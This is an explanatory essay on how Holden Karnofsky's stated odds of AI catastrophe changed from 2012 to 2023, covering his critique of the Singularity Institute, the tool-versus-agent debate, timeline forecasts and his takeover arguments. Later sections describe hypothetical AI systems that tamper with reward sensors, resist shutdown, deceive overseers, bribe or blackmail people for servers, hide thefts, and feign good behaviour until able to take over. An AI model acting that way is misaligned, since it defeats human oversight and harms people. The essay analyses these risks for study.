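# Holden Karnofsky's stated odds of an AI catastrophe, 2012 to 2025

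## Karnofsky, the Singularity Institute and the odds he gave in 2012

Holden Karnofsky co-founded GiveWell, which studies charities and recommends a few to donors, and Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that became a major funder of work on the dangers of advanced AI. He joined the AI company Anthropic in 2025. Since 2012 he has said publicly, many times, how likely he thinks advanced AI is to cause a catastrophe. He has usually given a limit, a range or a verbal description rather than a single number, and his statements concern different disasters under different assumptions.

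A funder's odds matter more than a pundit's because the funder makes grants based on them. In 2012, Karnofsky examined the case for AI risk made by the Singularity Institute, a charity that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Its budget was $541,080 in 2009, so a GiveWell recommendation could have transformed it. Open Philanthropy later set up a team to test the beliefs behind its choice of causes, with a special focus on AI. Carlsmith (2025), who worked on that team, recalls in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* a summary of the hypotheses they investigated: "AI soon, AI fast, AI big, AI bad."

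### Four parts of a risk figure

A percentage means almost nothing unless people know what event it refers to, what conditions it assumes, what period it covers, and whether it is an estimate, a range or a bound. Suppose an engineer tells a town that it faces a 90% chance of a flood. She could mean damp cellars or flooded streets. She could also mean 90% if the levee breaks, which is a conditional probability. If the levee has a 5% chance of breaking, the overall probability of a flood by that route is only 0.05 × 0.9, or 4.5%. The period matters because a flood this winter and a flood at some time this century call for different plans. Finally, "90%" is a point estimate, "between 50% and 95%" is a range, and "more than 50%" is a bound, which the engineer could honestly give whether she believed the chance was 55% or 99%.

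P(doom) is a popular term for a person's subjective probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction. The term roughly defines the event but often leaves the time period unspecified.

### What he thought before 2012

In *Singularity Summit* (2010), a short GiveWell blog post, Karnofsky wrote that he saw "enormous risks and upsides" in artificial intelligence, but he gave no number. He thought it a shame that so many people laughed the subject off, though he did not consider the Singularity Institute a strong opportunity for donors. When a reader asked in January 2012 whether he still held these views, he said he held all of them.

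Karnofsky debated the matter in 2011 with Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a supporter of the Institute, first by telephone and then over several weeks by email. In their published exchange (Karnofsky and Tallinn 2011), the numbers came from Tallinn and, as in the flood example, covered different events and periods. He put the probability of "us dying from an AGI disaster" in double digits, without specifying a period. (In this debate, AGI, or artificial general intelligence, meant a computer vastly more intelligent than people in every relevant way.) He also gave double digits for a "hard takeoff" this century, meaning a leap to such a machine too fast for anyone to react. He gave at least a 10% chance that AGI itself would arrive within two decades.

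Karnofsky said that the last of these did not sound unreasonable. He gave no figures of his own because he thought that quantifying a probability he had little sense of would make his message less clear. He thought it most likely that specialised AI programs would overtake the Institute's work before AGI existed. He saw another strong possibility that the whole framework was wrong for reasons nobody could yet foresee. He gave AGI scenarios the relatively small remaining probability, and among them he mostly expected a machine that, like Google Maps, would work out plans and report them without acting on them.

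In 2011, the AI danger that worried Karnofsky most was that an owner would misuse such a machine. He told Tallinn that it would be "an enormously dangerous entity", since it would serve any aim its owner had. A greedy owner could ask it for superweapons and take over the world before anyone else had a rival machine running. He thought it would be safe with a well-meaning owner who accepted checks from other people.

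### First objection: a "Friendly" agent would still be dangerous

Karnofsky published *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute* on the web forum LessWrong on 11 May 2012 to explain why GiveWell did not plan to recommend the charity. He began with the Institute's argument as he understood it, which was that someone might build an AGI in the next 20 to 100 years. The AGI would probably have a utility function, a rule that scores states of the world, and would try to maximize the score. It would be too powerful for people to stop. Since the things humans value are a tiny subset of what is possible, almost any utility function that people wrote without great care would lead the AGI to wipe them out. The Institute called an AGI with a safe utility function "Friendly" and any other AGI "Unfriendly", and wanted to develop a theory of Friendliness before anyone built an AGI.

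Karnofsky then considered a scenario in which the Institute had nearly everything it hoped for. It had built an AGI and had a formal argument, which it believed airtight, that the AGI's utility function was Friendly. 100 of the world's most intelligent and relevantly experienced people had checked the argument. Karnofsky believed that if the Institute then switched the AGI on, the probability of an outcome "essentially equivalent to what a UFAI would bring about" (UFAI means Unfriendly AI) exceeded 90%.

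He admitted that he had no tight argument for this. He borrowed an analogy to cryptography from Wei Dai, a LessWrong commenter. Even after decades of practice, cryptographers still prove a scheme secure and then discover that the proof was wrong or relied on a bad definition of security. Karnofsky thought the analogy was too mild. Programmers might capture their values perfectly and find that those values lead to catastrophe. Or the utility function might be sound while the machine's model of the world contains a flaw that surfaces only after it has changed a great deal. His underlying concern was a general intuition that complex plans usually fail without feedback, and this plan could not be tested before it was carried out for real.

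Luke Muehlhauser, then the Institute's executive director, agreed in his reply of July 2012 that Friendly AI was very hard. He added other difficulties, such as that the machine's values might change for the worse as it revised its basic concepts, or that the people able to build it might prefer a machine that made them king of the universe. But he thought Karnofsky's objection had little force unless somebody could name a safer course. A commenter in *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 1*, a LessWrong discussion, similarly argued that a dedicated team might fail, but that an Unfriendly AI is almost certain if nobody tries. Karnofsky did not accept that his case depended on having an alternative ready, because there might be safer approaches that the Institute had not thought of or that later tools would make possible.

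In *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* (2012), Eliezer Yudkowsky, the Institute's best-known researcher, disputed Karnofsky's number. He argued that a 90% chance of failure was too low if Karnofsky imagined a team that put all its effort into a proof and none into choosing the right thing to prove. But he asked how Karnofsky could know in advance that a team would fail if it chose carefully what to prove and built in ways to catch its own errors. Yudkowsky argued that the human mind is complicated and the pitfalls are deep, but that both are finite. Given two hundred years and no penalty for wrong guesses, he would be "pretty relaxed about the outcome".

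That is a fair challenge to a figure above 90% from someone who admits he has no tight argument. But the two hundred years without penalty are a significant concession, because freedom to guess wrong and try again is the feedback that Karnofsky said the plan lacked. The two men agreed more about how dangerous a single untested launch would be than about whether careful work beforehand could make up for the missing tests.

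### Second objection: tools and agents

As an alternative, Karnofsky proposed building what he called a tool rather than an agent. Google Maps is a tool in this sense. It considers many routes, scores each for distance and likely traffic, and displays the best one, which the user can follow, adjust by changing the settings, or ignore. It is not designed to bring about any state of the world, so tricking the user would serve no purpose. Tools and agents both start by calculating which action A would maximise some parameter P, given a fixed data set D, but an agent then carries out A instead of presenting the result to the user.

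- A tool summarises the calculation for the user, including what A is, what it would probably cause on the way, and which other actions also score well.
- An agent executes A.

Karnofsky argued that wherever programmers can separate the two steps, they can have the software carry out the second as a tool would. He believed that practically all existing software allowed this. IBM's Watson acted as an agent on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, but it could just as well display its best candidate answers with a score for each. A tool-AGI would let people inspect its reasoning and test a utility function before giving it to any agent, and it might help so much with the theory of Friendliness that earlier work would become pointless. Karnofsky thought the Institute was more likely to raise the risk of extinction than to lower it, if it had any effect at all, because it was ignoring this option and preparing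 to launch agents.

Yudkowsky replied that "just make suggestions" is an English phrase and not yet a design. Google Maps can use well-known search methods on a road network, but a machine that plans in the wider world cannot score every possible action, so it has to invent promising ones. He compared this to solving Rubik's Cube. Anyone can check what a sequence of moves does, but mathematicians and computer scientists needed 30 years to show that 20 moves always suffice and to write a program that finds such solutions. A planner that outdid them would have to do original research and write its own code, rather than just rank a list of options.

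The display step worried Yudkowsky just as much. If the machine proposes a DNA sequence for a protein to cure cancer, people cannot verify how the protein will fold, so they must take the plan on trust. Telling the machine to choose explanations that leave the user with accurate beliefs creates other problems. Yudkowsky took an example from a LessWrong commenter, in which a patient asks for the cheapest way to be rid of a disease and the machine replies that the patient is certain to die soon. The patient then commits suicide, which makes the prediction correct and ends the disease at no cost.

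Yudkowsky also doubted that software naturally takes the form of tools. He pointed out that computers reallocate memory without asking permission, cars apply stability control without suggesting it to the driver, and trading programs place orders within microseconds. Muehlhauser added that the power of agents gives teams an incentive to build them, so even if the first six teams built only tools, the seventh could build an agent and destroy the world. Karnofsky had already addressed a similar concern. He wrote that a programmer reckless enough to unleash an agent for the sake of power would hardly stop to apply a theory of Friendliness, so the remedy was security against such people. This is a good argument against the Institute's plan, but it doesn't reduce the danger from the seventh team.

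In a comment under Yudkowsky's reply, Karnofsky illustrated his proposal with AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical definition of an ideal learning agent. A program would compute AIXI's best policy, print it in readable form and answer questions about its effects. The user would adjust the program until the policy looked safe, and only then carry out the policy by other means. Yudkowsky answered that the scheme fails at its first step. AIXI's formula scores the data that reach its sensors, and it predicts those data using a vast collection of programs whose inner workings no human can interpret. Nobody knew how to make AIXI aim at anything in the outside world, so the printed policy would not be a plan for what the user wanted. Karnofsky later gave up the tool argument.

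Karnofsky never put a probability on disaster with tools. In 2012 he called them dangerous but much safer than agents, a comparison that doesn't show how likely he thought disaster was with either.

### Third objection: a scenario with many parts

The last of Karnofsky's three main objections was that the Institute's work would matter only if several separate things were all true. The probability of such a conjunctive scenario can be small even when each part sounds plausible. Karnofsky thought that the Institute's scenario depended on a sudden jump from specialised programs to AGI, and he saw no public argument that this was likely. Without such a jump, specialised tools might first improve people's understanding so much, or change the world so much, that any theory of Friendliness from 2012 would be useless.

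Karnofsky argued that even with a jump, the theory might not apply. Programmers judged the intelligence of Siri, Apple's voice assistant, by how much it helped people, so in practice they didn't test separately for "intelligent" and "Friendly". Perhaps the intelligence of a successful AGI would likewise have Friendliness built in. From these arguments he drew his other figure, a probability of over 90% that, seen from "the relevant future", the Institute's distinction between Friendly and Unfriendly goals would look "essentially nonsensical, irrelevant and/or unimportant". Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, had voiced a very similar suspicion on the 2011 call with Tallinn.

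Muehlhauser replied that the case for concern needs far fewer assumptions. He argued that machines will eventually perform most tasks, that they will not necessarily do what people like, that people can raise the chance that they do, and that the work should start now. None of this, on his account, requires a sudden jump. He also wrote that the Institute did not want researchers tied to one design, since part of their job would be to judge which lines of work later developments might make obsolete. Karnofsky answered that a charity with such a broad mission has to meet a higher standard, because donors have less to judge it by. His 90% applied to one specific distinction, and he had given no odds on the much wider claim that Muehlhauser was by then defending.

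### What the two figures imply

| | Launch of a "Friendly" agent | Relevance of the distinction |
|---|---|---|
| Event | An outcome as bad as an Unfriendly AGI would bring | "Friendly" versus "Unfriendly" proves nonsensical, irrelevant or unimportant |
| Condition | The Institute builds an AGI that it believes Friendly, has experts check the argument, and switches it on | None |
| Period | None | None beyond "the relevant future" |
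| Form | Bound: over 90% | Bound: over 90% |

Neither figure is an overall probability of catastrophe. The one about the launch is conditional on the Institute launching such a machine, and Karnofsky gave no probability for that. If the Institute had a 1% chance of ever doing so, this route would add between 0.9 and 1 percentage points to the total risk. The figure about the distinction is a forecast that a concept will turn out not to matter.

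Karnofsky did not state a ceiling on the odds of the disaster the Institute described, but one can be inferred from his words. In that disaster, an AGI with the wrong goals destroys humanity, so the distinction between right and wrong goals would have mattered. If the distinction had less than a 10% chance of mattering, the disaster had less than a 10% chance of happening.

The ceiling covers only that kind of disaster. A person might use a tool-AGI to take over the world, or AI might cause a catastrophe in some way that the Institute's terms do not describe, and Karnofsky did not estimate the odds of either. If, for illustration, such disasters had a 20% chance in the futures where the distinction does not matter, those futures alone would contribute more than 18% (0.9 × 0.2) to the total risk. His 2012 statements are compatible with a total risk of 2% and with one of 25%.

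Karnofsky rejected the Singularity Institute and its particular argument, but his post did not dismiss AI risk. He called the reduction of existential risk "a fairly promising area for philanthropy" and planned to investigate it further. He also listed some more familiar doubts: AGI might be far off, it might be less powerful than the Institute supposed, and it might prefer to negotiate with people rather than attack them. He wrote that if those had been the only objections, he would have found the Institute's case strong and its scenario likely enough to warrant investment. He complained that the Institute lacked impressive endorsements, had few objective achievements, and had lost $118,803 to a theft in 2009. Muehlhauser, who read a draft, said that the complaints were generally either correct or ones that the Institute had not answered in clear writing.

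Karnofsky also rejected an argument from some of the Institute's supporters that with stakes this high, even a tiny chance of success justifies a donation. He regarded this as a form of Pascal's Mugging, a thought experiment in which a stranger extracts money by promising or threatening something so vast that even a minute probability seems to justify paying. He objected to relying on a huge payoff when he could not gauge its probability at all, not to acting on small probabilities as such. In the comments on GiveWell's 2010 post, he said he would spend money to remove a danger with a one-in-a-billion chance of killing a billion people, provided he was confident of the figure. Muehlhauser replied that the Institute did not rely on tiny probabilities, since it held that the chance of a large impact was not tiny. For donors set on existential risk, Karnofsky suggested a donor-advised fund,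 an account that holds money for later gifts to charity, until they found better organisations to support.

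## How he came to take the risk seriously, 2013 to 2018

In September 2016 Karnofsky announced that he had gone from doubting whether anyone should fund work on AI risk to advocating it. He summarized his reasons in a post on Open Philanthropy's blog, *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (2016), which linked to a much longer personal document, *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind Over the Last Several Years*. The longer document is the fullest account of why he changed his mind, though he wrote it from memory.

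### What he had read into the experts' silence

Karnofsky first heard the case for AI risk in 2007. He accepted early on that extremely powerful AI was possible in principle and that nothing guaranteed it would share human values. But he felt unqualified to judge MIRI's ideas, so he looked at who endorsed them. Hardly anyone with relevant expertise did, which he considered the most important fact about the organisation.

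In 2012, Karnofsky reasoned roughly that the more important a topic is, the more likely it is that some community of credentialed people understands it deeply. MIRI's topic was supposed to be enormously important, so it ought to have experts, and MIRI's staff did not seem to be them. The real experts were saying nothing, and to him the easiest explanation was that they had strong counterarguments and weren't bothering to engage.

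The argument about tools and agents was his best guess at what those counterarguments were. Friends in technical fields found it intuitive, and no MIRI supporter he spoke to had a good explanation of why future AI would be an agent. But in an interview, *The world's most intellectual foundation is hiring* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018), he recalled believing that a really good counterargument probably existed, even if it wasn't the one he had in mind. Yudkowsky could therefore rebut the tool argument without refuting the broader belief behind Karnofsky's scepticism.

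### Conversations, a book and a conference

The inference began to weaken in 2013, when Karnofsky moved to San Francisco and met more AI professionals. They told him that their colleagues were mostly uninterested in MIRI's concerns or afraid of looking unserious if they discussed them, and did not necessarily have concrete reasons for dismissing the risk. Open Philanthropy began a brief investigation in January 2014, and by June he guessed that researchers were neglecting the problem without good reason and that work on it might help.

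Karnofsky felt that the most dramatic change came with *Superintelligence* (2014), a book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom about machines that far exceed human intelligence. He had skimmed it before publication and thought its message very similar to MIRI's, but clearer and more careful. He would have strongly predicted that AI researchers would ignore it or pan it. Instead it drew much favourable attention, and Stuart Russell, a mainstream AI researcher, agreed that there was a "value alignment problem", the problem of giving a machine aims that match human values. Karnofsky did not find the published criticisms compelling. None of the AI researchers he read used anything like his tool argument, and friends in the field told him that many of the book's points were new to their colleagues, who were therefore unlikely to have had an unpublished rebuttal.

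In early 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with dangerous technologies, held a conference on AI safety in Puerto Rico. The open letter that followed was worded too broadly for Karnofsky to read it as a clear endorsement of Bostrom. But reports from the meeting convinced him that his guess that there were strong hidden counterarguments was false. He concluded that no academic field was "the locus of relevant expertise" on AI risk. The subject mixes technical and social questions, and no branch of computer science had a practical reason to take it up.

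He later checked this more directly by talking to AI researchers. In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a 2016 post explaining why Open Philanthropy would make the subject a priority, he reported that he and his colleagues had approached 35 researchers and spoken to 25, making a particular effort to find sceptics. They met fewer strong sceptics than they expected, and most of the researchers had spent little time on the question. The sample probably overrepresents sympathetic researchers, since a few prominent ones who might have been highly sceptical declined to talk.

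All this was good evidence against the 2012 inference. It was much weaker evidence that AI would cause a disaster, because finding that nobody has refuted an argument doesn't establish how likely its conclusion is.

### Why agents began to look easier to build

Karnofsky also came to think that, with methods such as reinforcement learning, it might be much easier and faster to build an effective agent than an effective tool. In reinforcement learning, a program tries out actions, receives a numerical reward, and learns whatever behaviour raises the reward. DeepMind, an AI company, had used the method to train a program that played Atari video games very well.

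His 2012 proposal had also assumed that people could inspect a program's reasoning before acting on its advice. Deep learning, which fits very complex models to large amounts of data, seemed to make this extremely hard. Karnofsky wrote that he had always recognised both possibilities but had intuitively thought them unlikely. In 2016 he considered the tool approach more likely to prove infeasible than he had supposed, though he did not call it hopeless.

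Some other causes had more to do with his attitude to philanthropy. He had once believed that plans almost never work without feedback, but he softened this view after reading about scientists, philosophers and donors who had achieved a lot mainly by reasoning. He had also come to view effective altruism more favourably. Many members of this movement, which tries to do as much good as possible with its resources, worried about AI. He acknowledged that his changing social circle had also influenced him, but he considered this influence minor. One of his housemates, Nick Beckstead, had worked at Bostrom's institute in Oxford.

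Karnofsky did not think he had been irrational before. He felt that new observations had changed his mind gradually, and he wrote that his new views might be at least as flawed as the old ones.

### "At least 10%" and "at least 1%"

Karnofsky's *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, dated 6 May 2016, contains his first widely cited AI forecast. He put the chance of transformative AI arriving within 20 years at "at least 10% with moderate robustness, and at least 1% with high robustness". Transformative AI here means AI that brings a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. The forecast is only about timing and does not estimate whether the result will be good or bad.

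He defined the two levels of robustness by imagining a maximally thorough investigation of the question. He was fairly, but not highly, confident that it would end in an estimate of at least 10%, and highly confident that the estimate would be at least 1%. Both figures are lower limits on the same probability.

Karnofsky based the forecast on two kinds of evidence. In the survey he considered most useful, leading AI researchers had named the year by which they saw a 10% chance of machines that could do most human jobs. The median answer was 2024 and the mean was 2034, both within the 20 years his forecast covered. He gave this limited weight because he thought the answers were mostly off the cuff. He relied more on long discussions with three friends who did AI research, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt. They were working with three other researchers to list the kinds of reasoning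 that AI could not yet reproduce. The list did not look especially long, and many of the items might have overlapping solutions. Taken together, the group's estimates implied a chance of 10% or more. Karnofsky admitted that his three friends were junior and not a representative sample.

In the spring of 2021, Rob Bensinger of MIRI criticised the form of this forecast in a comment on Carlsmith's *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* (2021) on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists. Bensinger granted that a lower bound is easier to defend and can be enough to justify a decision, but he argued that it leaves readers without the actual estimate and anchors them to the lowest number in the author's range. He thought effective altruists habitually understated both the risk from AI and how soon AI might have large effects, and he compared this to experts playing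 down their worries early in the COVID-19 pandemic. Cautious statements that are each reasonable when made can together give a community a badly skewed picture.

Carlsmith's draft put the chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 at about 5%, and he was defending that figure, not Karnofsky's. He replied that people deciding what to work on may have reason to focus on the higher estimates, but that a best guess should not be biased in either direction.

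Karnofsky had explained in 2016 why he gave only a lower bound. He had seen no data or arguments that justified confidence about timing, and he thought the only defensible position was very high uncertainty. After a year of investigation, he called the lower bound the "one claim I am comfortable making".

That explains why he published a lower bound, but Bensinger's concern about lower bounds was justified. Even when Karnofsky referred to his "best-guess probability", he wrote it as 10% or more, so a reader can't tell whether he believed 12% or 40%. In the post on priorities he also wrote of discounting the stakes for a "10% chance that this is relevant in the next 20 years", without the words "at least". The closest he came to an upper limit was his remark in the same post that transformative AI was "quite plausibly more than 100 years away", which rules out little except near-certainty.

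### Accidents and misuse

Karnofsky sorted the worst dangers of AI into two classes, misuse and accidents. Misuse means that authoritarians, terrorists or others seeking power use AI to develop an enormously powerful technology. He thought the potential damage from misuse was nearly limitless and might be permanent, but he did not estimate how likely it was. In an accident, the AI system itself pursues a harmful goal. Misuse had been his main AI worry in 2011, but by 2016 he gave accidents at least as much space.

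He described how an accident might happen. Programmers give a system a goal that differs slightly from what they want, or the system encounters conditions unlike those in its training. As it becomes more capable, it pursues the goal in ways that are more effective and harder to understand, so people struggle to tell harmful behaviour from clever behaviour. A reinforcement learner, for example, might learn that it can get the maximum reward by tampering with its reward sensor and then preventing anyone from switching it off. It might learn this only once it was sophisticated and had access to a lot of real-world data, so it could pass every earlier test. Institutions racing to deploy powerful systems might not take enough care to prevent such an accident.

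Karnofsky gave no number for a globally catastrophic accident. His "rough impression" was that it "does not have a high overall likelihood", though he thought it might be likely enough to matter a great deal given the stakes. This judgment allowed for the precautions he expected people to take, so we can't infer from it how dangerous he thought AI would be without them. It also left out misuse and had no time limit. His wording is compatible with a chance of 2% or 15%. He had heard very large differences of opinion and could imagine changing his view significantly "in the next year or so".

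He expected AI's effects to be mostly good, whether or not transformative AI came soon, and mentioned better medical diagnosis, fewer traffic accidents and faster progress on clean energy. He argued that economic and technological development had usually benefited people, often after much pessimism about particular inventions. He also expected that many people would be intensely aware of the dangers by the time transformative AI was close.

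### Why a modest probability was enough

Karnofsky therefore changed his mind about whether the risk deserved priority, but he did not announce a high probability of catastrophe. His 2012 statements implied a chance below 10% that an AGI with the wrong goals would destroy humanity, which is consistent with everything he wrote in 2016 about the likelihood of accidents. He may well have raised his private estimate, since he now called the alignment problem a real risk, but he published nothing that shows by how much.

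He used expected value, the size of an outcome multiplied by its probability, to argue for prioritizing AI risk. Suppose transformative AI has a 10% chance of arriving within 20 years and, if it arrives, a 5% chance (a figure invented for illustration) of causing an accident that kills everyone. The overall chance of such an accident is then 0.1 × 0.05, or 0.5%. With about 7.4 billion people alive in 2016, that amounts to 37 million expected deaths, not counting future generations. A donor who removed a hundredth of the risk would prevent 370,000 deaths in expectation.

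Open Philanthropy already gave money in this spirit, an approach it called "hits-based giving". Karnofsky explained it in 2018 with the example of ten grants, nine of which fail miserably while the tenth succeeds well enough to justify them all. AI risk also met the organisation's other tests for a cause, because he thought few funders were working on it and had come to believe that researchers could do useful technical work straight away. If he had seen only a negligible chance of transformative AI within 20 years, he would have kept AI as a focus area but given it a lower priority. The 2016 commitment was mainly of senior staff time, and he planned to review it after about a year.

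In 2012 Karnofsky had rejected arguments that relied on huge stakes when nobody could estimate the probability. In 2016 he explained that his new argument was different because his 10% figure came from an investigation that could have produced a lower one, not merely from being unable to prove the number was smaller. The figure would have been lower, for instance, if his advisers had found many more unsolved problems or had been less optimistic themselves. He also gave 5% or less to other developments that a casual observer might have thought about as likely, such as meat grown from stem cells becoming competitive with ordinary meat within 20 years. This is a good defence of his probability that transformative AI would arrive, but he offered no comparable analysis of the probability that it would then go wrong, and the expected value depends just as much on that.

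### The 2018 interviews

Karnofsky discussed AI at length in two interviews in 2018 and gave no odds of a catastrophe in either. In *Holden Karnofsky Fireside Chat (2018)*, he told the philosopher Will MacAskill that people might be living through "the highest upside, the highest downside" ever seen. He also described a rough benchmark for grants meant to protect humanity's long-term future. Open Philanthropy guessed that it could spend over $10 billion on pandemic countermeasures at a cost of $245 trillion per extinction prevented. A grant of $24.5 million would meet that benchmark if it lowered the chance of extinction by one in ten million. He called the analysis very questionable and thought that most of the organisation's spending could do better.

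Robert Wiblin, the other interviewer, asked whether Karnofsky had made a 180-degree turn since 2012. Karnofsky said the change was not subtle, but he might not call it "a 180". His 2012 post had dealt mostly with one organisation, and he did not necessarily now agree with MIRI in those specific disputes. He now regarded alignment as one of the most important problems in the world and gave MIRI a lot of credit for seeing it early. But he named a major pandemic as one of his top guesses for the cause if humanity were wiped out within 50 years.

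He repeated that transformative AI had at least a 10% chance of arriving within 20 years, but he didn't think Open Philanthropy had done "a wonderful job" on the question. He wanted to hire someone to work on it full time.

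## His estimates from 2021 to early 2023

In 2021 Karnofsky set out his view of AI in "The Most Important Century", a series on his blog, Cold Takes. He argued that AI able to automate scientific research could bring about in ten years changes that people might otherwise expect to take 100,000 years. The series contains his best-known forecast of when such AI would arrive. Over the next two years he developed a separate argument about what might go wrong after it arrived.

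### When transformative AI might arrive

In *AI Timelines*, one of the posts in the series, Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two thirds by 2100. These figures don't measure the chance that such AI would cause a catastrophe. In 2016 he had put the chance by 2036 at 10% or more, so his estimate for that date had hardly changed, but he now gave approximate point estimates for later dates.

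He based the forecast on a survey of AI researchers and on technical reports, many of them by Open Philanthropy.

| Basis | By 2036 | By 2060 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey of AI researchers | About 20% | About 50% | About 70% |
| Cost of training an AI model as big as a human brain ("biological anchors") | Over 10% | About 50% by 2055 | About 80% |
| Years, researchers and computing power devoted to AI so far | 8% | 13% | 20% |
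| Karnofsky's own estimate | Over 10% | About 50% | About two thirds |

The third forecast is much lower because it uses only basic facts about how long and how hard people have tried to build such AI without success. Karnofsky concluded from it that an early arrival shouldn't be too surprising, since the field is young and investment is growing fast. *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines*, an outside review, found his figures reasonable given the reports. This supports his summary of the reports, but the reports could still be wrong.

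Karnofsky no longer saw the lack of expert support as a reason to wait. He wrote that insisting on a robust consensus before acting was "a dangerous reasoning pattern". He compared the situation to the COVID-19 pandemic, which was also unfamiliar to institutions and made delay harmful.

He still did not want to rely on tiny probabilities. In a 2021 podcast interview, 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on the most important century*, he said that much of the case for action might hold even if the chance of living in the most important century were only 0.1%, though he wasn't sure. Open Philanthropy was acting on what he considered "a really good chance".

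### How AI systems could defeat humanity

The chance of disaster depends on how likely AI is to arrive and how likely it is to take over once it exists. Karnofsky first considered whether AI systems could win if they tried. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 Cold Takes post, he asked readers to suppose that people had, for some strange reason, built AI systems that worked together to overthrow them. He used "defeat" to mean that everyone could be "killed, enslaved or forcibly contained", so the takeover he described might not end in extinction.

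Bostrom had argued that a superintelligent machine could win by inventing weapons and manipulating people. Karnofsky thought that AI systems no more capable than people could also win, through sheer numbers. Training an AI system takes far more computing power than running it. He calculated from his colleague Ajeya Cotra's biological anchors report that whoever trained the first human-level system, in about 2036, could use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies for a year, over 1,000 times the staff of Google and perhaps 5–10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money to rent more hardware and find ways to run more copies on each machine, so there might soon be billions.

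Karnofsky argued that people might not be able to stop the AIs by switching off servers, because the AIs might bribe, deceive or blackmail people into renting servers for them, or use a company's own machines while appearing to do its work. He thought they would mostly behave well until they could act together, as rebels often do before a revolution. He didn't think a balance of power between companies or countries would help if the AIs sided with one another against humans.

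That last condition is open to doubt. In Astral Codex Ten's *Why I Am Not (As Much Of) A Doomer (As Some People)* (2023), the blogger Scott Alexander imagined one robot that wants to make sugar crystals and another that wants to make protein crystals. Each might find people better partners than the other robot. Millions of AIs would also have to discuss a revolt at length, and people might notice. This objection is weaker against Karnofsky's example, in which hundreds of millions of AIs are copies of one system and may well share an aim.

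### Unintended aims and unreliable tests

Karnofsky then explained why AI systems might try to take over. Developers reward answers that human judges like, but confused or misinformed judges sometimes penalise honest answers and reward ones that mislead them. Training can therefore teach a system to deceive people, and may also give it aims that nobody intended. Whatever those aims are, avoiding shutdown and gaining power would usually help the system achieve them. Karnofsky told Cold Takes readers to "expect disaster" from AI that had such aims and was powerful enough to defeat humanity.

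He gave four reasons why tests might not reveal the problem:

- A system that behaves well looks the same as one that hides its misbehaviour well. He called this the Lance Armstrong problem, after the cyclist who seemed unusually clean because he concealed his doping so skilfully.
- A system may behave well only while people are in control, just as King Lear could not tell how his daughters would treat him once they had his kingdom.
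- Current systems may be too weak to show the behaviour that researchers need to study, so testing them is like studying human medicine only in mice.
- Later systems may far exceed human abilities, and nobody has experience with anything like that.

*How we could stumble into AI catastrophe*, published on Cold Takes in January 2023, tells a story about how this could happen. Companies tell AI systems to make money, and the systems start stealing it from bank accounts. The companies penalise the thefts they discover, and the number of incidents falls. But the systems may have learned only to avoid thefts that people are likely to uncover. An executive who sees a chart of falling incidents can't tell whether the systems have become honest or more careful about getting caught.

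Karnofsky thought disaster was likely if developers pushed ahead with these methods and took no specific countermeasures. He did not say how likely, and he expected developers to take at least some precautions. He described a plausible way for training to go wrong but did not establish how often that would happen.

### Between 10% and 90%

In August 2022, he published a numerical range for the odds of AI takeover in *How might we align transformative AI if it's developed very soon?* (Karnofsky, 2022). It was the first of several posts that used a method he called nearcasting, which means answering questions about transformative AI on the assumption that it arrives soon, in a world much like today's. He imagined a leading company, Magma, that could build transformative AI within a year and had between six months and two years to make it safe before a competitor was likely to deploy its own.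 For the sake of the exercise, he also assumed that the standard training method would by default produce AI that tried to overpower humanity.

Karnofsky wrote that he had little sympathy for anyone who put the odds of takeover in this nearcast below 10% or above 90%. His own estimate presumably lay between those limits, but he did not say where.

He repeated the range in *High-level hopes for AI alignment*, a post on his blog Cold Takes, where he quoted his earlier sentence but replaced the words "in this nearcast" with an ellipsis. Someone who read only the later version could easily think the range applied to AI takeover in general. In the same post he rejected the idea that humanity is doomed if transformative AI comes soon. He gave researchers roughly even odds of learning to detect deception inside AI systems if they had less than a decade, and expected them to succeed if they had several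 decades.

The range was so wide partly because a few unknowns could change Karnofsky's view completely. The outlook would be good almost regardless of anything else if training turned out not to produce systems that feign good behaviour. If AI systems became vastly more capable than the people supervising them, he would be extremely pessimistic. He thought the first unlikely and did not expect the second, so a great deal depended on whether developers could get AI systems to check one another's work honestly.

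Two other figures from this period are easy to mistake for his own odds. In January 2023 he said that estimates of the risk from misaligned AI ranged from about 1% to about 99%, but he was describing how much people disagreed. In March 2023 Scott Alexander included Karnofsky at 50% in a list of AI risk estimates on Astral Codex Ten, but noted that the figure was for "a somewhat related question", so it can't be taken as his p(doom).

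If there is a 50% chance that transformative AI arrives by 2060, and the chance of takeover after that is between 10% and 90%, then the overall chance of a takeover by such AI is between 5% (0.5 × 0.1) and 45% (0.5 × 0.9). Using a two-thirds chance of arrival by 2100 gives a range from about 7% to 60%. Karnofsky did not publish this calculation, and it applies limits he set for AI that arrives very soon to AI that might arrive decades later.

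Even so, the example suggests why he might have preferred a range. Almost all the spread comes from the chance of takeover, and a single figure such as 25% would hide that spread. His estimates were also unstable. In March 2023 he said his odds of living a few more years, about 50 more or "a zillion more" were quite volatile.

### Success without dignity

On 14 March 2023 Karnofsky published *Success without dignity*, in which he disagreed with Yudkowsky's view that humanity was almost certainly doomed. He thought humanity had a "nontrivial" chance of avoiding AI takeover even in a minimal-dignity future, in which the research fields and communities focused on existential risk from misaligned AI hardly grow and produce no very surprising insights. In a footnote he defined "nontrivial" as "Like >10%".

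This figure is the chance of avoiding a takeover, so it implies that the chance of takeover in a minimal-dignity future is below 90%, which could mean 85% or 15%. Karnofsky believed that more work on safety would improve the odds, so if he expected the field to grow, his overall estimate of the chance of takeover should have been lower than his estimate for this future. He set aside catastrophes other than takeover. In 2025, he returned to the idea of success without dignity.

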